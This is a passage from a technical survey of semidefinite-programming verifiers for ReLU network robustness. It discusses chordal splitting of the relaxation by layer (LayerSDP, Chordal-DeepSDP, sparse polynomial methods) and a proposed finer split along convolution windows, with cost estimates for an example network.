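The matrix has determinant 4t − 4, and it has no negative eigenvalue exactly when t ≥ 1. We can split it by writing t = p + q, with p in the block for {a, b} and q in the block for {b, c}. The first block has diagonal entries 2 and p and off-diagonal entry 1, so it has no negative eigenvalue exactly when 2p ≥ 1. Likewise, the second block requires 2q ≥ 1. We can choose p and q to satisfy both conditions exactly when t ≥ 1, in agreement with the theorem.

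If t is 0.5 and we treat the two zeros as missing, both 2 × 2 blocks have determinant 0 and no negative eigenvalue, so the completion theorem guarantees that a completion exists. Setting the missing entries to 2 gives one, because the matrix is then the product of the vector (√2, 1/√2, √2) with its own transpose. Leaving them at 0 does not, because the determinant is then −2.

The second theorem fails if the graph is not chordal. For example, take a cycle of four nodes with 1 on the diagonal, 1 on three of the edges and −1 on the fourth. Each 2 × 2 block is positive semidefinite. But if the full matrix were a table of dot products, it would describe four unit vectors, and the three edges with entry 1 would make all four equal. The last entry would then have to be 1 rather than −1. A verifier that checks only the 2 × 2 blocks would accept this matrix anyway. Its bound would still be safe,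 because the block checks allow every matrix that the full constraint allows, but the bound could be looser.

The sum of squares that proved the bound for the two-unit network is a split of the first kind. Each ReLU contributes one square, which involves only the constant, the two inputs and that ReLU's output. One square contains the term 0.354x₁x₂ and the other contains −0.354x₁x₂, so the blocks need a fill-in entry for x₁x₂, even though the two terms cancel in the sum and leave a zero in the full matrix.

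### The chain of layers

Let x be the input of the example network and z₁, z₂ and z₃ its three hidden layers. The ReLU equation for a unit in z₂ multiplies its output by itself, by units in z₁ and, through the bias, by the constant. The interval bounds involve only squares and single variables, and the margin is linear in z₃. The products therefore fall into these positions, marked with a dot:

| | 1 | x | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
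|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | • | • | • | • | • |
| **x** | • | • | • | | |
| **z₁** | • | • | • | • | |
| **z₂** | • | | • | • | • |
| **z₃** | • | | | • | • |

If we treat each layer as one node, the graph is a chain with the constant 1 joined to every node. It is chordal, and its maximal cliques are {1, x, z₁}, {1, z₁, z₂} and {1, z₂, z₃}.

In the primal SDP, the objective and the constraints use only the entries of the lifted matrix P in the dotted positions. The other entries can take any values that keep P positive semidefinite, so the completion theorem applies, and the verifier can replace P with one matrix for each pair of adjacent layers. In the dual form, the matrix of multipliers has zeros in the empty positions, so the splitting theorem applies. Both splits leave the optimum unchanged.

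Treating a layer as a single node also fills in the products of two units in the same layer, although the constraints use only the squares. This is hard to avoid between fully connected hidden layers, because any two units in one layer form a four-node cycle with any two units in the next. Units in a convolution layer have fewer connections, but splitting by layer does not exploit this.

The smaller matrices overlap. The layer z₁ appears in two of them, so the products of its entries must have the same values in both. Enforcing this for a shared layer of n units takes about n²/2 equations. Splitting therefore replaces one large matrix with smaller ones but adds many equations.

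### LayerSDP

In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues applied this idea to the lifted matrix in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. Their verifier, LayerSDP, makes three changes to the 2018 SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues.

1. It adds the upper line of the triangle relaxation for every ReLU, as a linear constraint on the first row of P. They call these constraints linear cuts.
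2. It removes units that are provably inactive on the whole perturbation set. With the cuts in place, their outputs are exactly 0, so removing their rows does not change the bound.
3. It replaces P with one matrix per pair of adjacent layers.

The cuts matter because the SDP can be looser than the triangle relaxation for a single unit. If the weighted sum s lies between −4 and 0, the unit always outputs 0 and the triangle relaxation is exact, but the SDP with only these bounds on s allows an output of 0.5 at s = −1. With the cuts, the bound is at least as tight as both the original SDP bound and the linear one, though not always tighter. In the two-unit network, each unit has the value 1.207ε at the SDP optimum, which is below the cut at 1.5ε, so the cuts don't change the bound.

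Batten and colleagues prove that splitting the SDP with cuts leaves its optimum unchanged. They also propose a faster, lossy version called FastSDP. Where two blocks share a layer, FastSDP equates their values for the units but not for the products of those values. The number of equations grows linearly with the width of the layer instead of quadratically. The bound is still at least as tight as the linear one.

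They tested eight fully connected MNIST networks on the first 100 test images. For seven of them, the paper gives verified accuracy and solve time per image:

| Hidden layers | ε | PGD ceiling | LayerSDP | FastSDP | 2018 SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 units, gradient penalty | 0.1 | 84% | 84%, 3,392 s | same | 80%, 17,726 s | 35% |
| 500 units, trained for linear bounds | 0.1 | 80% | 80%, 12 s | same | 80%, 2,453 s | 79% |
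| 200, 100 and 50 units, PGD training | 0.1 | 94% | 91%, 160 s | 72%, 81 s | 82%, 3,974 s | 65% |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 91% | 75%, 545 s | 24%, 31 s | 2,456 s | 21% |
| 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 86% | 35%, 470 s | 18%, 39 s | 2,386 s | 18% |
| 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 96% | 92%, 2,133 s | 33%, 89 s | 16,030 s | 30% |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 91% | 42%, 1,874 s | 27%, 131 s | 19,698 s | 27% |

On the four deep networks, FastSDP verified hardly more images than the linear program. Most of the SDP's advantage on these networks therefore depends on the equations between products, which are the computationally demanding part of the split. LayerSDP also did much better than kPoly, a linear method that relaxes several units together, on the 6 × 100 and 6 × 200 networks, where kPoly's reported results are 44% and 57%. On the two nine-layer networks, kPoly did better, verifying 37% of images against LayerSDP's 35% on 9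 × 100 and 51% against 42% on 9 × 200.

Better interval bounds may explain part of LayerSDP's gain in accuracy over the 2018 SDP. The accuracies for the 2018 SDP come from the original paper, which used more images and simple interval bounds on the hidden units, while Batten and colleagues used a tighter method for these bounds. Their linear program verifies 65% of images on the PGD-trained network, compared with 0% in the 2018 experiments. The solve times are more comparable because Batten and colleagues ran the 2018 SDP on their own machine, although only on three images per network.

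### What made LayerSDP faster

Batten and colleagues varied ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on the eighth network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units. They found that LayerSDP was two orders of magnitude faster than the 2018 SDP and verified more images. At ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the 2018 SDP verified fewer images than the linear program did, so the weakness that the cuts fix also appears in trained networks.

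They attribute this speed-up to the combination of removing inactive units and splitting the matrix by layer. If time grows with the cube of the number of rows, the split can account for only a small part of it. The undivided matrix has 913 rows and the blocks have 849 and 129, so the cubes of the block sizes add up to 81% of the cube of 913. Under the same assumption, removing units does not explain a hundredfold gain either, because the 784 inputs remain. Even with all 128 hidden units gone, the matrix would have 785 rows, and the cube would fall only to 64%. Removing units also removes constraints, which may explain some of the rest. The conversion routine that Batten and colleagues took from SparseCoLO, a package for sparse SDPs, may also have contributed by finding smaller blocks than whole layers.

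The two networks with a single hidden layer of 500 units are a cleaner test because they have only one pair of adjacent layers, so there is nothing to split by layer. LayerSDP was still 5 times as fast on one and 200 times as fast on the other.

The layer split does explain the gain for the deep networks. If 6 × 100 means six hidden layers of 100 units, and so on, the speed-ups predicted from the cubes of the block sizes are 3.6, 6.3, 6.1 and 11.7, in the order of the table. The measured speed-ups are 4.5, 5.1, 7.5 and 10.5. Removing inactive units also contributed to the measured speed-ups, so the agreement is partly luck, but it supports using the cubes as a rough guide for other networks.

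### Splitting the dual

In *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) found that the matrix in DeepSDP, the dual form that searches for multipliers, has a block-arrow sparsity pattern, with overlapping blocks along the diagonal and a full row and column for the constant. This is the dotted pattern above with the constant moved to the end. They reformulated the problem to use this pattern and reported a significant speed-up on fully connected networks without loss of accuracy.

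Xue and colleagues extended this approach in Chordal-DeepSDP. They say the earlier work only conjectured that DeepSDP has a chordal pattern, and that it restricted the properties a user can verify. The restriction doesn't affect robustness, because the margin is linear in the last hidden layer, but it affects properties that involve products of inputs and outputs. For example, if a network predicts a machine's next state from its current state, a limit on the distance between the two states involves such products, since ‖f(x) − x‖² contains the term −2x·f(x).

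These products join the first layer to the last hidden layer, turning the chain of layers into a ring. A ring of four or more layers is not chordal, even with the constant joined to every layer. Xue and colleagues therefore fill in all entries between the last hidden layer and the other layers. Each maximal clique then contains two adjacent layers along with the last hidden layer and the constant. They prove that the resulting smaller conditions are equivalent to DeepSDP for any quadratic property of the inputs and outputs.

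The last hidden layer now appears in every block, which makes the blocks larger. A second level, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, reduces them again. In every clique after the first, it sets the entries between the last hidden layer and the clique's two adjacent layers to zero. This splits the clique into one block for the two adjacent layers and the constant, and another for the last hidden layer and the constant. The printed rule includes the final clique, but that clique has to be an exception because it is the only one that covers the entries between the last two hidden layers, and setting these to zero would disable the multipliers that use them.

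Any proof found at the second level is also a proof at the first. Xue and colleagues conjecture the converse because they saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments. This is weak evidence, since they tested only bounds on the outputs and on the ratio ‖f(x)‖/‖x‖. Written as a quadratic condition, a bound on the ratio involves squares of the inputs and a quadratic expression in the outputs, but no products of inputs and outputs. It therefore doesn't link the first layer to the last, and the first theorem already guarantees a split into pairs of adjacent layers. The second level allows that split when the final clique is left whole, so no loss could have occurred. The conjecture remains open for properties that do link inputs to outputs.

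### Deep networks and solver effects

To obtain deep networks, Xue and colleagues trained a small network to predict the motion of a cart with a pole balanced on it, one time step ahead, then chained copies of it to predict several steps. One version of the small network has four hidden layers of 40 units, so three copies give twelve hidden layers and a matrix of 485 rows. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on this problem, even with 692 gigabytes on the server, so they compared all three methods on a second version with layers of 10 units. Both levels of the chordal method were significantly faster than DeepSDP on that version.

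The advantage depends partly on the solver. DeepSDP often ran more than ten times faster when Xue and colleagues used a package to convert the SDP to its dual before solving it. This surprised them because their solver works on the primal and dual problems together. With this conversion, undivided DeepSDP was more than three times as fast as Chordal-DeepSDP on the 40-unit networks. It also outperformed the second level on sufficiently shallow networks, but the second level scaled best as depth increased.

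The 40-unit tests went up to 30 steps. A network with 30 steps has 120 hidden layers and a matrix of 4,805 rows, not far below the example network's 5,589, but most of the second-level blocks for adjacent layers have only 81 rows. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not decompose wide layers, because each block must hold two whole layers.

### Polynomial multipliers

Newton and Papachristodoulou later used the same chain for a more precise method, in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*. DeepSDP weights each constraint by a number. Their method can instead weight it by a polynomial in the network's variables. Suppose that the constraints have the form gᵢ ≥ 0 and hⱼ = 0, and that the aim is to prove that an output y is at most γ. The verifier looks for polynomials sᵢ and tⱼ such that

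γ − y − Σ sᵢgᵢ − Σ tⱼhⱼ

is a sum of squares, and each sᵢ is one too. For any real run of the network, the hⱼ are 0 and the gᵢ and sᵢ are nonnegative. The expression is also nonnegative, so γ − y must be. An SDP can search for such polynomials, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm, where m is a vector of monomials and Q is a matrix without negative eigenvalues.

A polynomial multiplier could introduce products between distant layers and break the chain, so the multiplier for a constraint may contain only variables from the two layers in that constraint. Q then splits as before, by the theorems on chordal graphs. This restriction can give looser bounds than unrestricted polynomial multipliers, since the sparse sums of squares are a subset of all sums of squares. It still allows tighter bounds than numerical multipliers do.

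The 2023 journal version of *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* compares the methods on a random ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and five layers of eight units:

| Method | Solve time | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse method, quadratic multipliers | 688 s | close to optimal |
| Sparse method, numerical multipliers | 3.3 s | same as DeepSDP |
| DeepSDP | 3.9 s | reference |
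| LayerSDP | 15.5 s | same as DeepSDP |

LayerSDP is the slowest of the three methods with equal bounds here, although it uses the layer structure and DeepSDP does not. On such a small network, the blocks save little time. The quadratic multipliers give much better bounds but take about 200 times as long as numerical ones.

The scaling tests used networks with up to several hundred layers of two units each, or with 100 layers of increasing width. The sparse method with numerical multipliers scaled better than DeepSDP and LayerSDP in both. Newton and Papachristodoulou chose deep, narrow networks partly to highlight the benefits of chordal decomposition, so we can infer little about wide image networks from these results. Quadratic multipliers would be far from practical for wide image networks. In the example network, the units of the convolution layers have about 11 million monomials of degree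 up to two, and without further reduction, the matrix Q for that block would need a row for each.

### Constraints that break the chain

Slope constraints can make DeepSDP's bounds tighter, but most of them conflict with the layer split. They are the inequalities for pairs of units that Fazlyab and colleagues proposed. For two units with weighted sums s and s′ and outputs z and z′, the constraint is

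(z − z′)((s − s′) − (z − z′)) ≥ 0.

The inequality contains the product of z and s′, where s′ is a weighted sum of the layer before the second unit. If both units are in the same layer, every product involves only that layer and the one before it, so the chain stays intact. If they are in different layers, the product links layers that the chain does not link directly. This happens even when the units are in adjacent layers, because s′ depends on the layer before the second unit's.

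The number of pairs is a second problem. The example network has 4,804 hidden units and therefore about 11.5 million pairs. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out slope constraints for both reasons. Xue and colleagues allow any quadratic constraint on one layer and its predecessor, including interval bounds and slope constraints within a layer, and prove that such constraints preserve the pattern. The tightest version of DeepSDP uses slope constraints between all pairs, so it cannot be split layer by layer.

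### Two wide layers in the example network

For ordinary robustness, the example network needs only the simple chain, with three blocks. If computation grows with the cube of the number of rows, the blocks compare with the undivided matrix of 5,589 rows as follows:

| Layers in the block, with the constant | Rows | Cube as a share of 5,589³ |
|---|---|---|
| Input and first convolution | 1 + 784 + 3,136 = 3,921 | 34.5% |
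| First and second convolution | 1 + 3,136 + 1,568 = 4,705 | 59.7% |
| Second convolution and linear | 1 + 1,568 + 100 = 1,669 | 2.7% |

The total is about 97%, so splitting by layer saves roughly 3%. The two convolution layers hold 84% of all rows, and because they are adjacent, one block must contain both. If the input and the three hidden layers were all the same width, the three blocks would total about 37%. With ten layers of equal width, counting the input, the total would be about 7%.

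Splitting the matrix into three blocks increases the number of distinct entries from 15.6 million to 20.2 million, because each shared layer appears twice. The blocks also have to agree on about 4.9 million products for the first convolution layer and 1.2 million for the second. That requires about 6.1 million equality constraints, whereas the undivided SDP has only about 20,000 constraints. According to *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, a standard interior-point solver needs memory that grows with the square of the number of equality constraints. Storing a dense system of this size would take about 300 terabytes. In practice one would merge some blocks to remove equations, as Batten and colleagues do, but merging moves the problem back towards the undivided matrix.

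Chordal-DeepSDP would do slightly worse. The network has four layers including the input, which gives two cliques, of 4,021 and 4,805 rows. The cubes of these row counts add up to 101% of the original's. The second level would not help, since these are the first and last cliques.

Removing inactive units would save more. If, for example, the bounds for an image proved half of the units in each hidden layer inactive, the undivided matrix would shrink to 3,187 rows, and the cube of its row count would fall to 19% of the original. Splitting the matrix by layer as well would reduce that figure to 15%. The actual share of inactive units depends on the image, the network and ε.

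The papers on layer splitting contain little about convolution. Xue and colleagues discuss wide layers as a limitation but don't mention convolutional networks in their limitations or future work. The future work in the 2022 version of *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* covers feedback control, trained rather than random networks, pruning and other activation functions. Batten and colleagues write that chordal decomposition applies directly to convolution layers and is beneficial there because these layers have their own sparsity and structure. They leave open how to unroll the layers efficiently and combine them with the decomposition. In the example network, any gain from this sparsity has to come from splitting the block of 4,705 rows by using the zeros between individual units of the two convolution layers.

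## Splitting the relaxation inside a convolution layer

Each unit of a convolution layer takes its input from one window of the previous layer, so most pairs of units in adjacent layers never occur in the same product. The layer split does not use this sparsity because it treats every layer as a single node. A finer split works with individual units and cuts the image into overlapping strips. On the example network, its largest block is three to seven times smaller than the layer split's, but more than a million shared entries must match across strips, and the size of the strips still grows with the width of the image.

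### Which units interact

The ReLU equation for an output zᵢ multiplies zᵢ by itself, by the constant and by the inputs in its window. In the first layer of the example network, a window contains at most 16 pixels. Each pixel away from the border lies in the windows of 2 × 2 positions, so it is multiplied by 64 outputs, four in each of the 16 channels. No ReLU equation multiplies two different pixels together, or two different outputs of the same layer.

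Other constraints do multiply inputs together. DeepSDP can describe an activation function by two lines with slopes α and β that enclose its graph:

(z − αs)(βs − z) ≥ 0.

The expanded product contains the term −αβs². Since s is a weighted sum of inputs, s² contains products of pairs of inputs. With one multiplier per unit, collected in a diagonal matrix Λ, these terms form a block proportional to WᵀΛW that couples the inputs to one another. Xue and colleagues include this block in their general formulation. It vanishes for ReLU, where α is 0, but remains for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope on negative inputs. Quadratic interval bounds on s produce the same pattern of coupling.

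The entry of WᵀΛW for inputs j and m is Σᵢ λᵢWᵢⱼWᵢₘ, which can be nonzero only if some window contains both inputs. Two inputs in a k × k window are at most k − 1 places apart in each direction. Each input therefore interacts with a neighbourhood of at most (2k − 1) × (2k − 1), as Chiu and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on affine-image propagation.

Stride can make the neighbourhood smaller. In the first layer of the example network, k is 4 and the bound is 7 × 7, but the windows start only at every second pixel. Pixel row 10, for example, lies in the windows covering rows 7–10 and 9–12, so it interacts with the six rows from 7 to 12. The neighbourhood is therefore 6 × 6, including the pixel itself. Allowing for the borders, 24,964 of the 614,656 entries of WᵀΛW (4.1%) can be nonzero, compared with all of them in a fully connected layer.

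These edges between inputs also appear as fill-in when α is 0, because two outputs whose windows share two inputs form a four-node cycle with them, as in the two-unit network. The algebra leads to the same pattern. Completing the square in

λz² − λzs = λ(z − s/2)² − (λ/4)s²

removes the output from the second term but leaves a multiple of s². If one eliminates all outputs in this way, the inputs of each window become a clique.

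### From signals to images

For a one-dimensional signal, the split works very well. Take a signal of n numbers and a kernel of length 3 with stride 1 and no padding. Joining all inputs that are at most two places apart makes the graph chordal, and its maximal cliques are

{1, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁, xᵢ₊₂, zᵢ}.

Each block has five rows, however long the signal is. For n = 1,000, the split replaces the undivided matrix of 1,999 rows with 998 such blocks, and neighbouring blocks share only three rows. The cubes of the block sizes add up to about 125,000, compared with 8 billion for the undivided matrix. More layers would make the blocks larger, but their size would still not depend on the length of the signal.

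The relaxation is harder to split for images, and treewidth measures how much harder. Any graph can be made chordal by adding edges where needed. Its treewidth is the size of the largest clique, minus one, when the edges are chosen to keep that clique as small as possible. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all n nodes are joined has treewidth n − 1. Zhang (2023), in *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth*, explains that reordering the rows and columns can reduce the block size, but the largest block always has at least treewidth + 1 rows.

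An n × n grid has treewidth n, a standard result in graph theory. Eliminating the nodes column by column achieves this value. Eliminating a node joins its remaining neighbours, so after the first column, a frontier of n nodes, all joined to one another, separates the eliminated part of the grid from the rest. Each clique contains this frontier and one more node, and no other order gives a smaller largest clique.

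The interaction graph for the first layer of the example network contains a 14 × 14 grid. The positions in one output channel are the grid points, and each neighbouring pair is connected through a different pixel that lies in both of their windows. Every chordal version of the graph therefore has a clique of at least 15 nodes, and the other channels can only increase this number.

For a fixed number of channels, an image with n columns has on the order of n² units, so the cube of the undivided matrix size grows like n⁶. A sweep across the image uses about n blocks with on the order of n rows each, so the sum of their cubes grows like n⁴. The saving is large for wide images, but much smaller than for signals, where the sum grows only like n.

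### Sweeping across the example network

The following estimate comes from counting the units in the architecture, not from an experiment. The second convolution layer has seven columns of positions, and the sweep uses one block for each. A block away from the border contains:

- the constant,
- one column of the second convolution layer, with 7 × 32 = 224 units,
- the four columns of the first convolution layer that it reads, with 4 × 14 × 16 = 896 units,
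- six columns of pixels, with 6 × 28 = 168 pixels,
- all 100 units of the last hidden layer.

This gives 1,389 rows, compared with 4,705 in the largest block of the layer split. The four first-layer columns together depend on ten columns of pixels, but the previous block already contains the constraints for two of these first-layer columns, so the block needs only six columns of pixels.

The last hidden layer appears in every block because it is fully connected to the second convolution layer. Eliminating one of its units early would join all 1,568 units of the convolution layer and destroy the local structure. Adding the hidden layer's 100 units to every clique avoids this. The graph stays chordal because each added unit is joined to every other node, so any cycle of four or more nodes through it has a shortcut. The extra rows increase the cube of an interior block's size by about 25%. This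 is acceptable, but a last layer of several thousand units would make up most of every block.

Narrower strips make the blocks even smaller. One can use a block for each of the 14 columns of the first convolution layer, containing that column, the four pixel columns it depends on and the two second-layer columns that depend on it. One can also move the 16 outputs at each first-layer position into a small block of their own. The table compares these options with the layer split, using the cube of the undivided matrix size, 5,589³, as 100%.

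| Split | Blocks | Rows in largest block | Sum of cubes | Equations between blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By layer | 3 | 4,705 | 97% | 6.1 million |
| By column of the second convolution layer | 7 | 1,389 | 9.4% | 1.1 million |
| By column of the first convolution layer | 14 | 885 | 5.1% | 1.6 million |
| The same, with separate blocks for first-layer positions | 210 | 661 | 2.4% | 3.3 million |

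The seven-block sweep reduces the sum of cubes about tenfold. All of these splits are exact, because each corresponds to a chordal graph that contains every edge of the interaction graph. The seven blocks also contain each window whole, so they can include the products in WᵀΛW for both convolution layers without extra computation. The 14-block split does not allow this, because the window of a second-layer unit can span up to four blocks.

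Local skip connections would also suit this split better than they suit the layer split, because they connect distant layers at nearby positions, and a strip contains several layers at roughly the same position.

### Overlaps and constraints that span blocks

Reducing the sum of the cubed block sizes saves time only if the solver spends most of its time on the blocks. For a standard interior-point solver, the equations between blocks may matter more. The undivided SDP has about 20,000 constraints, and a dense linear system with one row per constraint takes up about 3 gigabytes. In the seven-block sweep, two neighbouring blocks share 605 rows and therefore about 183,000 entries, each of which needs an equation. The part of the linear system for a single boundary would take up about 270 gigabytes, and there are six boundaries. An interior-point solver could therefore need far more memory after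 the split.

Zhang studies chordal conversion, which avoids these equations. It keeps a single sparse matrix and requires each clique's submatrix to have no negative eigenvalue, so there are no copies to match. Giving each submatrix its own variables made the commercial solver MOSEK between 2 and 100 times slower in his experiments. On one electricity grid planning problem with about 82,000 rows, chordal conversion took 4 hours on a four-core workstation with 32 gigabytes of memory. An earlier computation with separate copies had taken 8 hours on 24 cores with 240 gigabytes.

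We should not expect the same gain for image networks. Zhang proves that the time per iteration grows linearly with problem size, but he treats the treewidth as a constant. His electricity grids have small treewidth for their size, while the blocks of the sweep have more than a thousand rows.

His theorem also requires small cliques in an extended interaction graph, which joins all variables that occur in the same constraint, even if the constraint never multiplies them together. The extra edges matter because a constraint that involves many blocks links them all in the solver's linear system. Zhang gives an example in which the original graph has treewidth 2, but the extended graph has treewidth n − 2 and the time per iteration still grows at least as fast as n³ after conversion.

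In a convolution layer, the extended graph joins the inputs of each window, and the seven-block sweep already allows for this. In the last hidden layer, however, the ReLU equation for each unit contains all 1,568 units of the second convolution layer, so the extended graph has a clique of 1,570 nodes. Adding the last hidden layer's 100 units to every block therefore keeps the blocks small but does not satisfy Zhang's condition.

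A running total can solve this problem. Each of these ReLU equations is a sum of terms that are linear in the entries of the lifted matrix, and each term lies in one of the seven blocks. Each block can add its terms to the total and pass it to the next block, and the last block enforces the equation. This takes one extra number per equation at each boundary between blocks, far fewer in total than the 183,000 shared entries. The ℓ2-ball constraint, which sums over all pixels, can be split the same way.

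Merging blocks also removes equations. In the table above, merging the 210 blocks into 14 roughly halves the number of equations but doubles the sum of cubes. COSMO, one of the solvers described in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, merges cliques automatically. It is a first-order solver, which takes many simple steps instead of a few computationally demanding ones, and each step processes the blocks separately. The sum of cubes is a better guide for such solvers, although, as Zhang notes, they can take many iterations to reach high accuracy. The tenfold figure is therefore an estimate of the reduction in computation per step, excluding the matching. The total reduction also depends on how the split changes the number of steps.

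### Extra cuts and smaller blocks

Constraints that tighten the relaxation can also add edges. The linear cuts from LayerSDP add none, because they use only the first row of the lifted matrix and the constant already belongs to every clique. Slope constraints on pairs of units do add edges, because a pair at opposite sides of the image joins two distant windows. The first convolution layer alone has 4.9 million pairs of units, and using them all would leave little sparsity. A verifier could avoid adding edges by using only pairs whose variables already share a block, but the bound may be looser than with all pairs.

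One could also make the blocks smaller by leaving out some of the fill-in. The bound remains safe but can become looser. The network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows the effect. In its exact split, both blocks contain the fill-in edge between x₁ and x₂. Without that edge, there are four blocks with one input and one output each:

{1, x₁, z₁}, {1, x₂, z₁}, {1, x₁, z₂} and {1, x₂, z₂}.

No block now contains both inputs, so the argument from the parallelogram law no longer applies. Set ε = 1 and let a be the value of x₁. The best choice for x₂ is 0, and the largest possible value of z₁ + z₂ is then

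a + √(2 + 2√(1 − a²)).

This is largest at a = √3/2, where it equals 3√3/2, or about 2.60. The exact split gives 2.41, the linear program gives 3, and the true maximum is 2. Leaving out a single edge loses about a third of the SDP's improvement over the linear program. The relaxation also can no longer prove that z₁ + z₂ is less than 2.5.

In an image network, giving every window its own small block would leave out many such edges. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* describes a general version of this trade-off. A factor-width decomposition uses all blocks of a size chosen in advance. The result is conservative, but less so as the blocks grow.

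### Bounding one unit from its own patch

The local structure also helps with the smaller problem of finding the range of a single hidden unit. The SDP uses these ranges as interval constraints. Chiu and colleagues note that tight ranges are critical for SDP relaxations of deep networks, but that computing them with the same relaxation takes too long.

A unit of the second convolution layer reads a window of 4 × 4 positions in the first layer, and these in turn read a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. The unit's weighted sum depends on nothing else. An SDP that bounds it therefore needs only

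1 + 10 × 10 + 4 × 4 × 16 = 357 rows.

Leaving out the rest of the network keeps the bound valid but may make it slightly looser, because interval constraints on other units can indirectly restrict the relaxed values inside the patch.

357³ is about 3,800 times smaller than 5,589³. Bounding all 1,568 units from above and below takes 3,136 of these small SDPs. Patches at the border are smaller, and the cubes of all the matrix sizes add up to 56% of 5,589³. By this measure, computing all the ranges takes 56% of the work of solving the undivided SDP once, provided that the small SDPs and the undivided one need a similar number of steps. The small SDPs are independent, so they can run in parallel, and they need solving only once for all nine margin problems for an image.

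This advantage shrinks with depth. If the example network had a third convolution layer with the same kernel size and stride, an interior unit of that layer would depend on a patch of up to 22 × 22 pixels. The matrix in its SDP would have 2,597 rows, one for each of the 484 pixels, 1,600 first-layer units and 512 second-layer units, and one for the constant. In the actual network, the third hidden layer is fully connected, so each of its units depends on the whole image.

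### Correlative and term sparsity

Polynomial multipliers give tighter bounds than numerical ones, but they make clique size matter much more. With monomials of degree up to two, a clique of n variables, not counting the constant, gives a matrix with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows. For the signal with kernel length 3, each clique has four variables and the matrix has 15 rows. For an interior block of the seven-block sweep, the matrix has 965,355 rows, so quadratic multipliers are still far from practical on the example network, even with the finer split.

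Two kinds of sparsity can reduce the size of these matrices. For constrained problems, *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* defines the first, correlative sparsity, by a graph that joins two variables if the objective multiplies them or if any constraint contains both. The multipliers for a constraint may then use only variables from a clique that contains all of that constraint's variables. In a convolution layer, the graph joins each output to all inputs in its window and joins those inputs to one another, the same window-sharing pattern as in WᵀΛW.

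The term sparsity graph has one node for each monomial. It starts with an edge between two monomials wherever their product occurs in the problem, and an iterative procedure then adds more edges. For the ReLU equation z² = zx₁ + zx₂, correlative sparsity joins x₁ and x₂ because both occur in the equation. If the only monomials are the constant and single variables, term sparsity does not join x₁ and x₂ at first because the product x₁x₂ never occurs. Making the graph chordal may still add that edge, as in the two-unit network.

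Using fewer monomials can loosen the bound. Newton and Papachristodoulou warn that a sum of squares may not exist with the remaining monomials, even when one exists with the full set. Their verifier combines both kinds of sparsity, but on fully connected networks each variable clique is a pair of whole layers. Convolution would make these cliques smaller, at least for signals and small parts of an image.

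*Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) comes closer to using the sparsity within layers. It bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Its method, LiPopt, uses sparse connections between units to build smaller linear programs, and the paper's definition of a network covers convolution layers. The experiments use random networks and networks trained on MNIST, with varying depth, width and sparsity.

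A later comparison suggests that the linear programs are somewhat less efficient than SDPs. The book *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) reports that, on most random networks with two layers of 80 units, the SDP method HR-2 was faster than LiPopt's third-degree linear programs and gave much better bounds. Fourth-degree programs gave tighter bounds than HR-2, but took longer and ran out of memory on some networks. On a fully connected network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, even the third-degree program ran out of memory. These results are for Lipschitz constants of fairly small networks, so we can't infer from them how fast an SDP verifier would be on a convolutional network.

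No published SDP verifier appears to split the relaxation along convolution windows. LayerSDP, Chordal-DeepSDP, and the method of Newton and Papachristodoulou all use whole layers. Chiu and colleagues use the window-sharing pattern on convolutional networks, but they replace the semidefinite constraint with a simpler condition instead of splitting it into cliques. Such a split could be tried with existing tools, since a general sparse solver can look for the cliques automatically when given the unrolled matrices.

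### When small blocks give the exact answer

An exact split reproduces the SDP bound, which may still be far from the true maximum. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) prove that small blocks can sometimes give the true maximum. Their theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, a separate interval for each input and a linear objective. It uses certificates made from polynomials of degree up to four.

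They first compute bounds on each unit and set aside those that are always active or always inactive. The remaining units form an input-sharing graph, in which two units share an edge if they read at least one common input. The theorem requires four conditions:

1. Each undecided unit shares inputs with at most one other undecided unit. The graph then consists only of isolated units and separate pairs.
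2. In each pair, the weights that the two units give to their shared inputs are proportional, so that the shared inputs affect both units through a single number. Each unit must also be able to take either sign whatever the shared inputs are, by varying its private inputs.
3. The isolated units satisfy one of the conditions under which earlier work had already proved exactness for a single unit.
4. Any inputs that appear directly in a pair's part of the objective do so in proportion to the weights through which they enter the pair. Such terms come from units that are always active.

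The proof fixes the shared number at each end of its range in turn. The two units then vary independently, and the convex hull of each unit's possible values is the ReLU triangle. All convex combinations of the points at the two ends give exactly the convex hull of the pair's possible values. Inequalities for single units are therefore enough to describe the pair, and each already has a certificate of the required degree. Different pairs have no variables in common, so their certificates can be added together.

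Azuma and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs in [−1, 1] and four hidden units, whose weighted sums are

u₁/2 + u₂, −u₁/2 + u₃, u₄ and u₂ + 2.

The fourth unit is always active. The first two share only u₁, and the third shares nothing with the other undecided units. The true maximum of the objective z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃ + z₄ is 6.5. MOSEK found a certificate for the pair, up to a numerical error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

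The conditions exclude most convolution layers. In the first layer of the example network, an interior unit shares pixels with 143 other units (3 × 3 positions in 16 channels, minus the unit itself). The first condition holds only if nearly all of them are decided. Two units at the same position in different channels can never form an allowed pair, because they have the same input window and so no private inputs. The two-unit network above fails for the same reason.

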